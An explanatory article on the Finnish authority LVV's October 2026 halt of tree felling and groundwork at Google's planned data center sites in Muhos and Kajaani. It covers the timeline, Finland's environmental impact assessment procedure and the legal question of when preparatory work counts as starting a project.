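# Finland's October 2026 halt to work at Google's data center sites in Muhos and Kajaani

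## What was halted, where and by whom

On 6 October 2026, the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, LVV) told Tuike Finland Oy, a subsidiary of Google, to stop preparing the ground for two data centers in northern Finland, one in the municipality of Muhos and the other at Otanmäki, in the city of Kajaani. Hundreds of hectares of forest had already been cleared. LVV told the company to stop immediately, and by 23 October at the latest, and not to resume until both projects had completed their environmental impact assessments (EIAs), the studies of likely environmental effects that Finnish law requires before a decision on a project of this size.

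LVV halted groundwork, as no data center building was going up at either place. Google's project web page, *Muhos, Finland* (2026), described the activity there in September as "preliminary infrastructure development" and said the company was preparing for the next phase of construction. In its announcement, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026) listed the halted work as felling trees, stripping topsoil, excavating, quarrying, crushing rock, moving soil, ditching, and building site roads and storage areas. Tuike could continue design, surveying, soil investigations and any other work that had minor effects and was easy to undo.

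LVV called its action a *kehotus*, a formal request to stop work voluntarily, backed by the threat of binding measures. Most English-language coverage called it an order, including Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *Finland orders halt to work on Google's data center sites*.

### The parties

Tuike Finland Oy is legally responsible for both projects. It files the assessment documents and has to answer LVV's letters. *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi* (Vuorela, 2023), a plan for assessing a project at Google's data center in Hamina, already listed Tuike as the developer, with a contact person at a google.com address. Google therefore did not set up the company for the northern sites. News reports use the names Tuike and Google almost interchangeably. According to Xinhua, Sari Multala, Finland's Minister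 of Climate and the Environment, told Finnish media after the halt that responsibility runs through the whole chain of subcontractors and ends with the international company.

LVV began work on 1 January 2026 as a national authority in the Ministry of Finance's branch of government. Its remit includes alcohol licensing, early childhood education, rescue services and the environment. In the second half of 2025, two regional state offices, the ELY Centres of Kainuu and North Ostrobothnia, were still collecting statements on the two assessments, so LVV took over procedures that were already under way. The felling started within three months of LVV's first day.

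Muhos and Kajaani, the host municipalities, had both welcomed the projects. Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026) reported that Muhos has a €26 million land use agreement with Tuike. Kimmo Hinno, the municipality's manager, called Google's investment "a landmark moment", and Kajaani's mayor, Joni Partanen, was about as enthusiastic. Although the municipalities stood to gain from the projects, they also help supervise them through their own building control authorities, so LVV put questions to them as well as to the company when it began to look into the felling.

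### How Google came to Muhos and Kajaani

Google has been in Finland since 2009, when it bought a former paper mill in Hamina, on the southern coast, and turned it into a data center. When it expanded to the north, it did not tell the municipalities its name for months, according to Kallio (2026), in *Google tuli pohjoiseen niin salassa, että Muhoksen johto meinasi heittää yhtiön ulos*, an analysis in the Oulu newspaper Kaleva. The leaders of Muhos nearly threw the company out of the town hall, as the headline has it.

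In late 2024 Google bought four parcels of land in Muhos and Kajaani, totaling about 1,400 hectares, from Metsähallitus, the state forest company. It paid about €27 million, or around €19,000 a hectare. The purchase did not commit Google to building anything. The data center trade publication DCD noted at the time that Google has a history of buying land, sometimes reselling it and building elsewhere. Antti Järvinen, Google's country director for Finland, said there was no final investment decision yet and called the purchase "the first step in a long process".

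The plans became more concrete in 2025, when Tuike's assessment programmes went out for comment. An assessment programme is the developer's plan for what the EIA will study. One of the bodies that commented was the Natural Resources Institute Finland (Luonnonvarakeskus), a state research institute, and its two statements give the basic dimensions:

| | Muhos | Kajaani (Otanmäki) |
|---|---|---|
| Project area | about 571 hectares | 405 hectares |
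| Server buildings planned | nine | eight |
| Possible source of cooling water | the river Oulujoki | Lake Oulujärvi |
| Date of the institute's statement | 30 October 2025 | 29 August 2025 |

The Muhos figures are in *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025), and the Kajaani figures are in *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025). The whole complex at Otanmäki might use up to 40 million cubic meters of water a year, mostly for cooling. About 30 percent of the cooling water would return to the lake. The final amount of water used depends on the cooling system Tuike chooses.

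The number of data center buildings at Muhos is uncertain. In September 2026 Demokraatti, carrying a story by the Finnish news agency STT, reported two, fewer than the table lists. Those two may be only a first phase.

On 9 September 2026, Google announced plans to invest at least €13 billion in digital infrastructure in Finland during 2027 and 2028, its largest single investment in Europe (Google, 2026). The money is for new data centers in Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala and for expanding the one in Hamina. Google did not break the sum down by site, so the total does not show how much investment the halt is delaying.

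Much of the announcement concerned electricity. Google signed a 22-year power contract with the energy company Fortum, meant to pay for keeping the Loviisa nuclear plant open past 2030. It also signed wind contracts that bring the new onshore wind capacity it supports in Finland to 629 megawatts, and a contract for a 94-megawatt battery near the Kajaani site, due in late 2027. Google said it chose the north because more of Finland's power generation is there and the grid has room for large new consumers nearby. Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, who heads the national grid company Fingrid, made the same case in a statement published with the announcement.

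Google promised €31 million for local communities over four years. It also promised to restore former forestry land next to all four data center sites and to give away any profits from selective tree harvesting during that work. But clearing for the data centers had been going on at two of those sites since the spring.

### From the first felling to the request

According to Xinhua, tree clearing began in March 2026, and earthmoving and other infrastructure work followed. Google announced the investment half a year after the clearing began.

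In April Tuike asked LVV to decide whether its project needed an EIA, so that permit decisions for the investment would not have to wait for one. LVV replied in May that no such decision was needed and that the assessment had to follow the normal process, partly because of the size of the area to be felled. STT found this exchange in correspondence between the company and the authorities, and Demokraatti published the story on 28 September. STT later wrongly described the April request as one for an exemption. Kaleva's *Oikaisu* (2026) carried STT's correction, which said that Tuike had asked for a ruling on its particular case. The difference matters in judging the company's conduct, because Tuike had asked whether the requirement applied, not to be exempted from it. By Xinhua's dating, however, some of the felling took place before Tuike asked.

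The matter became public in September. On the 17th, the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation told STT that it suspected illegal felling at both sites, and the company denied breaking the law, as Lapin Kansa's *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026) reported. The next day LVV asked Tuike, Muhos, Kajaani and the two building control authorities to explain what had happened at the sites. Their answers were the basis for the request of 6 October. Tommi Muilu, who heads LVV's environment department, said the answers showed that large-scale preparation was already under way, and that this kind of work changes the environment and has effects an EIA is meant to identify.

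### Why the halt left out Vaala and Hamina

LVV's request covers two of the four places in Google's plan, and the agency did not explain in its announcement why it left out the other two. The most likely explanation is that LVV was responding to work it had asked about, since its September questions concerned only Muhos and Kajaani.

The Vaala project was also at a much earlier stage. *Vaalan datakeskuksesta on saatavilla uutta tietoa* (Salmela, 2026) reported on 1 October that Tuike had delivered the project's assessment programme to LVV, which puts it about a year behind Muhos and Kajaani. Hamina is an existing data center, where Tuike had begun a separate assessment in January 2023.

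### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Google buys about 1,400 hectares in Muhos and Kajaani from Metsähallitus |
| August–October 2025 | The Natural Resources Institute comments on the assessment programmes for both sites |
| March 2026 | Tree clearing begins |
| April 2026 | Tuike asks LVV to decide whether its project needs an EIA |
| May 2026 | LVV answers that the ordinary assessment procedure applies |
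| 9 September 2026 | Google announces its €13 billion plan |
| 18 September 2026 | LVV asks Tuike and the two municipalities for explanations |
| 6 October 2026 | LVV asks Tuike to suspend preparatory work at both sites |
| 11 October 2026 | Google replies that it has suspended the work |
| End of October 2026 | Oulu police announce a criminal investigation into the work at Muhos |
| 24 November 2026 | LVV accepts necessary water management works at Muhos |

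### Google's reply and the position in early December

LVV had given Tuike until 14 October to respond in writing and say whether it intended to comply. Work at the sites stopped in the week of the request. Google replied on Sunday 11 October that it had suspended the preparatory work at both sites but reserved the right to continue "stabilization works" if LVV allowed them, according to Koskela (2026), in *Google vastasi viranomaiselle*. Three days later, it said it would resume work only once the assessment procedures were finished, according to Rahko (2026), in *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua*. *Google’s Finnish Data-centre Expansion Has Become an Environmental Test Case* (2026), from the small news site All Things Nordic, reports that Google also apologized. In September, the company had said on its Muhos page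 that all work was "proceeding in full compliance with obtained permits".

The reservation about stabilization mattered because a stripped building site cannot be left alone through a wet autumn. Muddy runoff from Muhos was already a separate problem by August. At the end of October, the Oulu police said they had opened an investigation into suspected impairment of the environment during the preparatory work (Demokraatti's *STT*, 2026). LVV also wanted a report from Tuike on its water management at the site and gave the company extra time to produce it, according to Rahko (2026), in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen*.

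On 24 November LVV accepted Tuike's plan. The company may carry out water management works at Muhos, including embankments, but only to the extent necessary. All other work there stays suspended until the EIA procedure is complete, as Demokraatti's *LVV* (2026) reported.

In early December 2026, the halt still applied at both sites, with the exception for water at Muhos, and the police investigation was still open. No one had announced that Tuike had filed the EIA report, the developer's own account of a project's effects, for either site.

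In October LVV passed on an estimate that both reports would be ready during 2026. LVV must still reach its own conclusion on each project after receiving the report, so some coverage was too optimistic in applying that estimate to the assessments as a whole. In mid-October, Kallio (2026) estimated in *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* that finishing the procedure could easily take half a year and that the sites might stand idle until spring. With no sign of the reports by December, work seems unlikely to resume before spring 2027.

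## What an environmental impact assessment is and when it is finished

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a project would probably do to people, land, water, wildlife and the climate, made while the developer can still change the plan. The developer writes the study, the public and other authorities comment on it twice, and a state authority then reaches its own view of the effects. Finland's *Act on the Environmental Impact Assessment Procedure* (2017; English translation, Ministry of the Environment), or EIA Act, sets the rules. It is meant to bring environmental effects consistently into planning and decisions, and to give everyone better access to information and more chance to take part.

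The Act is based on EU directive 2011/92/EU, which the EU amended in 2014. The directive requires member states to have projects assessed before approving them if they are likely to have significant environmental effects. It requires one round of public comment, on the developer's finished report. Finland adds an earlier round on the plan for the study, so that people can object to what the developer intends to leave out before the study starts.

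### From the programme to the reasoned conclusion

A developer must assess any project whose type and size are on the project list in Annex 1 of the Act, without a separate decision by the authority. For other projects, the authority decides case by case whether the likely effects are serious enough to require an assessment. Tuike asked LVV for such a decision in April 2026.

The procedure formally starts when the developer files its assessment programme with the coordinating authority, the state body that runs the procedure. The ELY Centres had that role until LVV took over. Tuike filed the Kajaani programme on 25 June 2025 and the Muhos programme on 16 September 2025.

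The authority publishes the programme and takes comments for 30 days, or up to 60 for a special reason. It then has a month to tell the developer what to add or change. At Muhos, anyone could submit an opinion between 29 September and 28 October 2025, according to the public notice, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *YVA-kuulutus* (2025). Apart from officials and company representatives, eight people came to the public meeting on 8 October and 26 followed it online. The ELY Centre received 16 statements from public bodies, companies and associations, and three opinions. It gave Tuike its own statement on 28 November.

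The next stage is the longest, and the developer sets its pace. The developer's consultants do the surveys and modeling and write the EIA report. The report must describe the project and the current state of the area, estimate the significant effects, compare the alternatives and propose ways to avoid or reduce harm. It must also explain how the developer has dealt with the authority's statement on the programme.

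Once the developer files the report, a second comment period begins, again lasting 30 to 60 days. The authority checks whether the report is good enough and has two months from the end of the comment period to deliver its reasoned conclusion. If the report lacks the information needed to support a conclusion, the authority can require the developer to complete it first.

LVV described this last step in June 2026, when it closed the assessment of another company's data center at Pyhäjoki, on the coast southwest of Oulu. *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelyn perusteltu päätelmä* (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, 2026) defines the reasoned conclusion as the authority's finding on the project's significant effects, based on the report, the comments and the authority's own examination. The assessment ends when the authority issues this conclusion.

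### What an assessment does not decide

An EIA produces information for later decisions and settles no permit questions, according to Tuike Finland's own programme for Kajaani, *Palvelinkeskus, Kajaani-Otanmäki* (2025). It neither approves nor forbids a project. If LVV found serious effects at Muhos, Tuike could still apply for its permits, and a mild conclusion would not entitle Tuike to any of them.

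Several authorities make the decisions. Each municipality has to adopt a detailed land use plan that allows a data center on the site. Tuike needs building permits, and an environmental permit if the combined fuel power of its backup generators exceeds 50 megawatts. It probably needs a water permit to draw from the lake or the river. Once it stores enough diesel, it also needs a chemical safety permit from Tukes, the Finnish Safety and Chemicals Agency.

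The assessment has force because an authority may not grant a permit for the project until it has the EIA report and the reasoned conclusion. The authority must also make sure the conclusion is still up to date, and its permit decision must show how it took the assessment into account. A developer who disregards a serious finding will therefore still have to deal with it in the permit process.

LVV now handles both assessments and permits, because in January 2026 it also became the state authority for environmental and water permits. On 5 October, the day before it asked Tuike to stop, it granted an environmental permit to a data center in the southern city of Lahti. That permit covers running backup generators and storing their fuel. The assessments at Muhos and Kajaani are far broader and cover noise, traffic, landscape, wildlife, groundwater and the lives of the neighbors.

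An EIA should also come before essential preparatory work, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto explained when it announced the halt. Tuike had similarly written in June 2025, nine months before the felling began, that a developer must study a project's effects before taking any step that matters for the environment. Whether felling and earthmoving are such steps is a separate legal question.

### Why these two projects need an assessment

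Both projects came under the Act because of their backup generators, which Tuike plans to run on light fuel oil if the grid fails. Point 7a of the project list covers boilers and power plants with a fuel power of at least 300 megawatts. The ELY Centre of Kainuu noted in its statement on the programme that the planned generators at Kajaani together exceed that limit. The ELY Centre of North Ostrobothnia cited the same point for Muhos.

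Fuel power is the energy in the fuel that a machine burns each second. A diesel generator turns roughly 40 percent of that energy into electricity, so the 300-megawatt limit corresponds to about 120 megawatts of backup electricity. Tuike Finland wrote that it planned to exceed the limit "significantly" at Kajaani, so leaving out a few generators would not take the project off the list.

The generators triggered the assessment, but once a project is on the list, the developer has to assess everything about it that is likely to have significant effects. The long study therefore covers forests and lakes too. The generators themselves would hardly ever run. Tuike expects to test each one for 5 to 10 hours a year and to keep enough fuel for 24 hours of operation.

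Clearing the forest may be a second reason to require an assessment. Parliament rewrote the project list with effect from 1 February 2019, in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelystä annetun lain liitteen 1 muuttamisesta* (2019). It includes permanently altering more than 200 hectares of continuous forest, mire or wetland, for example by removing the trees for good. Tuike would pass 200 hectares by clearing a little over a third of the Muhos project area, or about half of the Kajaani area. The ELY Centres did not need this entry in 2025 because the generators alone required an assessment, but LVV cited the size of the felling area in its May 2026 reply to Tuike. If Tuike redesigned its backup power to get under 300 megawatts, the forest entry could still require an assessment.

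### What Tuike proposed to study

Both programmes have a zero option, in which Tuike builds nothing, and two pairs of alternatives, one for cooling and one for the pace of construction.

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the buildings have to get rid of. In the first cooling alternative, water carries the heat from the server halls to cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates. At Kajaani, evaporation could take up to 28 million cubic meters a year out of Lake Oulujärvi, or nearly 900 liters a second on average. Water returned to the lake would be somewhat more concentrated and, by Tuike's preliminary estimate, at most one degree warmer than the lake. For Muhos, the regional council, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan liitto, put the withdrawal from the river Oulujoki at about 20 million cubic meters a year.

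The second alternative uses air coolers and chillers with closed water loops. It needs much less water and more electricity.

Under the construction alternatives, Tuike would put up the eight buildings at Kajaani either one at a time, over 15 to 20 years, or several at once, over 6 to 10 years. The faster option would cause more noise, dust and traffic at any given time.

The two cooling alternatives in each programme use the same site and the same number of buildings and generators. Only the zero option leaves the forest standing.

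Tuike disclosed little about electricity. It wrote that demand at Kajaani would be significant on a Finnish scale and that the center would normally run at 60 to 85 percent of its peak power, but it did not say what the peak was. It treats the number and output of the generators, the cooling capacity and the exact floor area as trade secrets, which it gives to authorities on request. For Muhos, the North Ostrobothnia district of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation used the information in the programme to estimate a power demand of 1 to 1.3 gigawatts. The association opposed the project and had incomplete data, but Tuike had published no figure to compare with its estimate.

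The Kajaani site is mostly commercial forest and drained peatland between a main road and a railway, with an old iron and vanadium mine on it, but Tuike's surveyors marked out 12 patches of valuable habitat there. Most of these are pine mires in or near their natural state. The nearest houses in the village of Otanmäki are about 150 meters from the boundary. Two protected Natura 2000 areas, Otanneva and Talaskangas, lie outside the site, and Tuike planned a separate assessment of the effects on them.

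In its programme, Tuike also gave a first estimate of which effects would matter most. It expected the main effects of construction to come from earthworks, the noise and dust of quarrying and crushing, traffic, and changes to nature, landscape, soil, groundwater and surface water. That list includes much of the work that LVV halted in October 2026.

### What the authority asked for at Muhos

The ELY Centre found that the Muhos programme broadly met the legal requirements, but most of its 36-page statement covered what was missing. The statement, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), called the planned study at least partly inadequate on people and living conditions, local business, vegetation, birds, large predators, fish and surface water.

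Tuike had left out some basic information, including how tall the buildings would be, how much ground they would cover, and the route of the 400-kilovolt power lines to the nearby Pyhänselkä substation. It also had not explained why the water intake had to be where it was, or offered an alternative. Two of the three people who sent in opinions had objected to that spot, and both suggested moving the pipes to where power lines already cross the river. The ELY Centre told Tuike to look at alternative locations if it could.

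The most pointed comment came from the energy company Fortum, which argued that air cooling alone would be best for the environment because it would have no substantial effect on the river. The full text is in the annex of comments from Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus (2025). Fortum has its own interest in the matter, since it produces hydropower on the Oulujoki, and it warned that the water withdrawal would affect all seven plants on the main channel. It also pointed to a fish farm at Montta that already has trouble keeping fish alive in warm river water.

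Several requests concerned the ground. The Geological Survey of Finland's maps showed a belt of black shale in the middle of the site. This rock contains sulfur and can release acid and metals when digging exposes it to air and water. The Survey advised mapping the belt more closely before any excavation or quarrying, and the environmental authority for the Oulu region called such studies essential. Field surveyors had also found a breeding and resting place of the moor frog in ponds on the site. The Nature Conservation Act forbids destroying or degrading such places.

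The ELY Centre wanted the report to set out the quality and area of the forest's trees and other vegetation, the amount of deforestation and the loss of stored carbon. It warned that the climate effects of construction might be significant in themselves. Tuike's contractors began clearing trees about four months later.

Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus also told Tuike in writing that an EIA is, at its best, a planning tool that helps a developer find an environmentally acceptable version of the project. As the work goes on, the developer has to be able to drop solutions that turn out to be unworkable or to cause serious conflict, and it may add new alternatives.

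### When the assessments could finish

In its June 2025 timetable for Kajaani, Tuike planned to file its EIA report at the end of 2026, and the authority was to issue its conclusion in early 2027. When the felling began in March 2026, the company was already working to this schedule, and the assessment still had most of a year to run.

An end date can be calculated from any filing date using the legal time limits and an assumption about how long LVV will take to publish the report. The table assumes 13 days, which is how long the ELY Centre took at the programme stage in Muhos.

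| Tuike files the report | Comments open | Comments close after 30 or 60 days | Reasoned conclusion due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 28 December 2026 | 27 January or 26 February 2027 | 27 March or 26 April 2027 |
| 31 December 2026 | 13 January 2027 | 12 February or 14 March 2027 | 12 April or 14 May 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 14 March 2027 | 13 April or 13 May 2027 | 13 June or 13 July 2027 |

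The last column gives deadlines, and LVV can finish sooner. The obvious comparison is the data center at Pyhäjoki, whose report LVV handled in the spring of 2026 under the same Act. The first version of that report, Vuorela's *Pyhäjoen datakeskus*, is dated 4 March. The Natural Resources Institute commented on 7 May (Luonnonvarakeskus, *Pyhäjoen datakeskus, YVA-selostus*, 2026), and LVV ended the procedure by issuing its conclusion on 17 June, 105 days after the date on the report. Counted from 31 December, 105 days would end on 15 April 2027, almost the same as the table's deadline with a 30-day comment period.

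Counted from LVV's request, Kallio's October estimate of half a year would mean the halt ends on 6 April 2027. To meet that date, Tuike would have to file its report by about 25 December if LVV allows 30 days for comments and uses its full two months. The estimate was reasonable when Kallio made it, but it had become optimistic by early December because there was still no report. With a 60-day comment period, the halt would end in late April or May even if Tuike files before the new year.

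The larger risk to the timetable is the quality of the report. The ELY Centre gave Tuike a long list of things to put right at Muhos, and if LVV finds the report too weak to base a conclusion on, the extra work will push the process past the dates in the table. Tuike decides when to file the report and controls much of its quality. With both sites idle, it has good reason to file quickly without letting the quality slip.

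## When preparatory work counts as starting the project

Authorities may not grant permits for a listed project until the assessment is finished, but the EIA Act has no equally plain rule about when a developer may start work on the ground. Section 2 of the Act as Parliament first passed it (*Laki ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelystä*, Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2017) defines nine terms, including the developer, the permit and the reasoned conclusion, but does not define "project". Section 35 allowed the authority to halt a project that needs no permit if someone started carrying it out before the assessment, but did not define what counts as starting. LVV and Google could therefore disagree about whether the projects had begun when the first trees came down in March 2026.

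Tuike told LVV in October that it had started the preparatory work based on its understanding of what current law required, according to Demokraatti's *Aloitimme valmistelutyöt perustuen käsitykseemme…* (2026). The company accepted full responsibility for the work and said that before starting it had been in touch with municipal building control, the Finnish Forest Centre (which supervises compliance with forest law) and LVV itself. The April request for a ruling, however, came about a month after felling began at Muhos. Antti Järvinen, Google's country director, said in an email that any failure to comply was unintentional. Google thus agreed to do what LVV asked without conceding that the work had needed a finished assessment.

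### LVV's argument, step by step

LVV sent Tuike a separate letter for each site and summarized its reasons in the announcement of 6 October. They amount to an argument in five steps:

1. Tuike has already done extensive preparatory work in the project areas.
2. This work changes the environment and has effects.
3. Identifying and assessing such effects is one of the central aims of an EIA.
4. Doing large-scale work first can weaken the assessment's influence on the project and leave less room to consider alternatives and prevent harm.
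5. The work must therefore wait until the assessment is complete.

Tuike would have had trouble disputing the extent of the work. *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites an estimate by The Guardian that 250,000 trees were cleared at Muhos. Demokraatti reported that satellite data used by the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat showed felling there until August. This evidence covers only Muhos, and LVV described the two sites together in its announcement, so Tuike would have had a better chance of disputing the extent of the work at Kajaani.

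On 18 September, LVV's view was that the preparatory work might have significant effects on the environment, according to Demokraatti's *Viranomaiset kiinnostuivat Googlen keskustyömaiden hakkuista* (2026). On 6 October, LVV's Tommi Muilu said without qualification that the work had effects, but did not call them significant. The omission matters because the Act applies to projects that are likely to have significant effects. However, LVV defined what Tuike had to stop as preparatory work that significantly alters the environment.

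A developer could therefore agree that felling changes a forest but deny that the change is significant, especially in commercial forest that the owner would eventually have felled. This objection is fair for felling alone, but much weaker once the topsoil is gone and roads and storage areas have replaced the trees. At Kajaani, the city was already dealing with the side effects of heavier work in the summer. In a decision addressed to Tuike on 6 August, the city administration (Kajaanin kaupunki, 2026) passed on advice to warn nearby residents about upcoming blasting. Vibration was not to harm neighboring properties, and dust was not to cause unreasonable harm to the nearest homes and other sensitive places.

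The claim about the aims of an EIA is close to the text of the Act, which says the procedure identifies, assesses and describes a project's likely significant effects. Tuike could hardly deny that the effects of earthmoving belong in that assessment, since it had included earthworks, quarrying and crushing in its own programme for Kajaani. Helsingin Sanomat later asked Sari Myllyoja, a unit head at LVV, whether Tuike had gone ahead without an assessment despite LVV's reply in May. Myllyoja said it rather looked that way. Tuike can say that it misread the law in March, but that is a poor explanation for felling trees in July, after LVV had replied.

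### Whether early work narrows the choices

LVV was most cautious about the effect of starting work before the assessment, with Muilu saying only that large-scale work can weaken the assessment's influence. Section 15 of the Act supports the concern. Under that section, developers are to study a project's effects as early in planning as possible, while the alternatives are still open, and the assessment must in any case be available when an authority decides on a permit. A developer could argue that the permit decision is the only firm deadline and that the rest is advice about good planning.

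Tuike could also have argued that felling the forest doesn't affect its choice between the two cooling systems, because both would stand on the same cleared ground. But felling does affect the choice of how fast to build. If Tuike put up the Kajaani buildings one at a time over 15 to 20 years, the forest on the last plots could stand for another decade or more. Clearing the whole site at the start would lose much of that benefit before anyone had measured it.

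LVV's point about preventing harm is even stronger. On a site of several hundred hectares, the obvious way to protect the valuable mires at Kajaani or the moor frog ponds at Muhos is to move a road or building away from them. If the assessment finds that a storage area would harm a mire, that finding is most useful before work destroys the mire. LVV only needed to show that early work could rule out some of the better alternatives, not that it had ruled out all of them.

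### From "should wait" to "must wait"

These points make a good case that the work *should* have waited, but LVV also needed a legal rule to say that it *must*. This is where a developer's argument is strongest. Section 25 of the Act holds back the permits but places no matching ban on the developer. Section 2 defines a developer as someone responsible for preparing *or* carrying out a project, so the Act distinguishes between the two, and section 35 mentions only carrying out. On this reading, Tuike was still preparing, and the Act did not require it to wait.

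LVV can reasonably answer that section 15 also mentions preparation, but in a sentence about when the assessment should take place within planning, where the word most naturally means design work, negotiations and applications. It is hard to read the same word as covering the removal of soil from a building site. Section 35 would also do little good if a developer could level the ground first and the project counted as started only when concrete work began.

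The Act as passed in 2017 does not explicitly require developers to delay preparatory work. Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV) based its request on section 32(2), which in the 2017 text only gave environmental authorities the general task of guiding and supervising the Act's implementation. LVV's stated principle that an EIA comes before "essential" preparatory work is therefore an interpretation of the Act's purpose, though a sensible one.

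Tuike told LVV that building control in Muhos had confirmed in June 2026 that it had received the company's notice and that work could begin. Building control can answer for the building rules it supervises, but it cannot end another authority's EIA early. By June, Tuike also had LVV's reply from May.

### What had to stop and what could go on

LVV did not stop all work, and the lists in its announcement are the best guide to which preparatory work it counts as starting the project. The table compares the work that LVV said Tuike had already done with the work its request covers.

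| Type of work | Already done, according to LVV | Under the request |
|---|---|---|
| Removing trees | Yes | Stop |
| Stripping topsoil | Yes | Stop |
| Building site roads and storage areas | Yes | Stop |
| Ditching | Yes, changes to ditches and culverts | Stop |
| Stormwater arrangements | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Digging, quarrying, crushing and moving earth | Not mentioned | Stop |
| Design, measurements and soil investigations | Not mentioned | May continue |
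| Other work with minor effects that is easy to restore | Not mentioned | May continue |

Neither list is complete, because LVV wrote "among other things" before the work to stop and "such as" before the work already done. The list of work to stop adds quarrying and crushing because LVV tried to prevent the next stage of the work as well as the stage it had found. It omits stormwater arrangements, which makes sense because bare ground still needs drainage, and in November LVV accepted water management at Muhos.

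The lists suggest a two-part test: how large the effects are and how easily they could be undone. Both considerations also appear in Annex 2 of the Act, which sets out the factors for deciding whether an unlisted project needs an EIA. Those factors include the size and geographical extent of the effects, how long they last and whether they are reversible. Annex 2 applies to a different question from the one at Muhos, but it shows that Parliament thought these features mattered. It also includes the sensitivity of the location, which LVV left out of its short description of permitted work.

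LVV's wording doesn't cover work whose effects are minor but hard to reverse. Work must stop if it significantly alters the environment, and it may continue if its effects are both minor and easy to reverse.

### Trying the test on harder cases

Boreholes are easy to classify as permitted preparatory work because LVV explicitly allowed soil investigations, and a crew can fill the holes afterwards. The environmental impact assessment (EIA) also needs drilling samples to map black shale properly, so banning boreholes until the EIA was finished would have made it harder to complete.

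The drill rig still needs a way to reach the site, but site roads are on the list of work to stop. Whether an access route counts as starting the project depends on what remains after the vehicles leave. If the crew lays timber mats over frozen ground and removes them before spring, the effects would be minor and the ground easy to restore. A gravel road with culverts, built on stripped soil, would have greater effects and be harder to undo, even if the developer called it temporary.

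Felling one hectare is a borderline case. It would clear less than 0.2 percent of the Muhos project area, and in an ordinary stand of commercial pine the effect is hard to call significant. But a grown forest takes decades to come back, so the hectare would not be easy to restore. LVV listed tree removal without a minimum area, so a cautious developer would not fell it. The case for waiting would be much stronger if the hectare surrounded a moor frog pond or was the first of three hundred to be cleared.

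Area is a poor measure of scale. A drainage ditch, for example, may be only a meter or two wide, but it can lower the water table well beyond its banks. An excavator can fill the ditch in an afternoon, but peat that has dried out and begun to decompose recovers more slowly. One more ditch may change little in forest drained decades ago, but it could do lasting damage in sulfur-bearing rock or a mire close to its natural state. LVV was right to put ditching on the list, although a rule about ditches works badly if it doesn't account for where they are dug.

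Felling 330 hectares fails both parts of the test. At Muhos, that would be about 58 percent of the project area. The felling might also count as a project by itself, because it is well over the project list's limit of 200 continuous hectares for permanently altered forest. Someone who permanently cleared 330 continuous hectares would need an assessment even with no plan to build anything. It would be odd to treat the same clearing as harmless preparation because a data center was to follow. A developer could still dispute whether the area was continuous and whether the clearing was permanent. Google's defense that the felling was forestry bears on whether it was permanent.

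### What EU law counts as a project

The EU directive behind the Finnish Act defines a project as construction works or other installations or schemes, or "other interventions in the natural surroundings and landscape", including the extraction of minerals. Soil stripping and ditching fit the second category even if no building follows.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the definition of a project broadly. Ireland had left demolition out of its assessment rules, and in *Commission v Ireland*, case C-50/09, the Court held in 2011 that demolition can be an intervention in the surroundings and therefore a project. Demolition is closely comparable to site clearance, since both tend to come before building and can destroy what an assessment should consider. But two weeks later, in case C-275/09 on Brussels airport, the Court held that renewing an operating permit is not a project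 if it involves no works or interventions that change the physical state of the site.

A borehole changes the site physically, but only slightly, so the definition alone would not distinguish it from felling 330 hectares of forest. The directive distinguishes them by requiring that the effects be likely to be significant. LVV's test of scale and reversibility makes much the same distinction.

Several rulings concern developers or governments that divided a large project into parts. In 1999, another *Commission v Ireland* ruling (case C-392/96) dealt with size thresholds for activities such as afforestation and peat extraction. Neighboring schemes could each stay below the threshold and escape assessment, although together they might do serious harm. The Court held that member states must not let developers get around the directive by splitting projects. In 2004, it applied the same reasoning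 to a section of roughly 13 kilometers on Spain's railway between Valencia and Tarragona (case C-227/01), since hardly any railway would need an assessment if governments could treat each short section as a separate project.

In 2019 the Court ruled in case C-411/17 on Belgium's extension of the operating life of two nuclear reactors at Doel, which required major upgrades. It treated the extension and the upgrades as a single project because they were inseparably linked. Clearing a site for a data center also raises the question of whether works are part of the same project as the activity they serve. Site roads and storage areas at Muhos have little purpose unless someone builds there, so it is difficult to treat them as separate from the project.

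These rulings only partly support LVV's case. In the Irish and Spanish cases, splitting a project could keep it out of assessment altogether. Tuike had submitted both of its projects for assessment, at full size, months before the felling began. If Tuike was at fault, it was for starting the felling before the assessment was complete.

The most useful ruling on whether work can start before assessment and consent is from 2008 and concerns a wind farm at Derrybrien in western Ireland, whose construction involved clearing forest and digging out peat. In case C-215/06, the Court held that a developer may not begin works relating to a project until it has carried out any assessment the directive requires and obtained consent. "Works relating to the project" covers more than putting up the turbines, and it is hard to see how it could exclude removing the forest and topsoil from a future data center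 site.

However, a directive binds member states, and an authority cannot enforce it directly against a private company, so LVV needs a basis in Finnish law. Finnish courts must interpret the Act in line with the directive as far as the Act's wording allows, so the EU definition could help LVV show that clearing is already part of carrying out the project. Tuike could reply that a court may interpret a prohibition but may not add one that Parliament left out. LVV has the stronger argument on large-scale clearing, because the Act does not define "project" and a broad reading would not contradict it. Tuike's reply would carry more weight for a single hectare or a short track.

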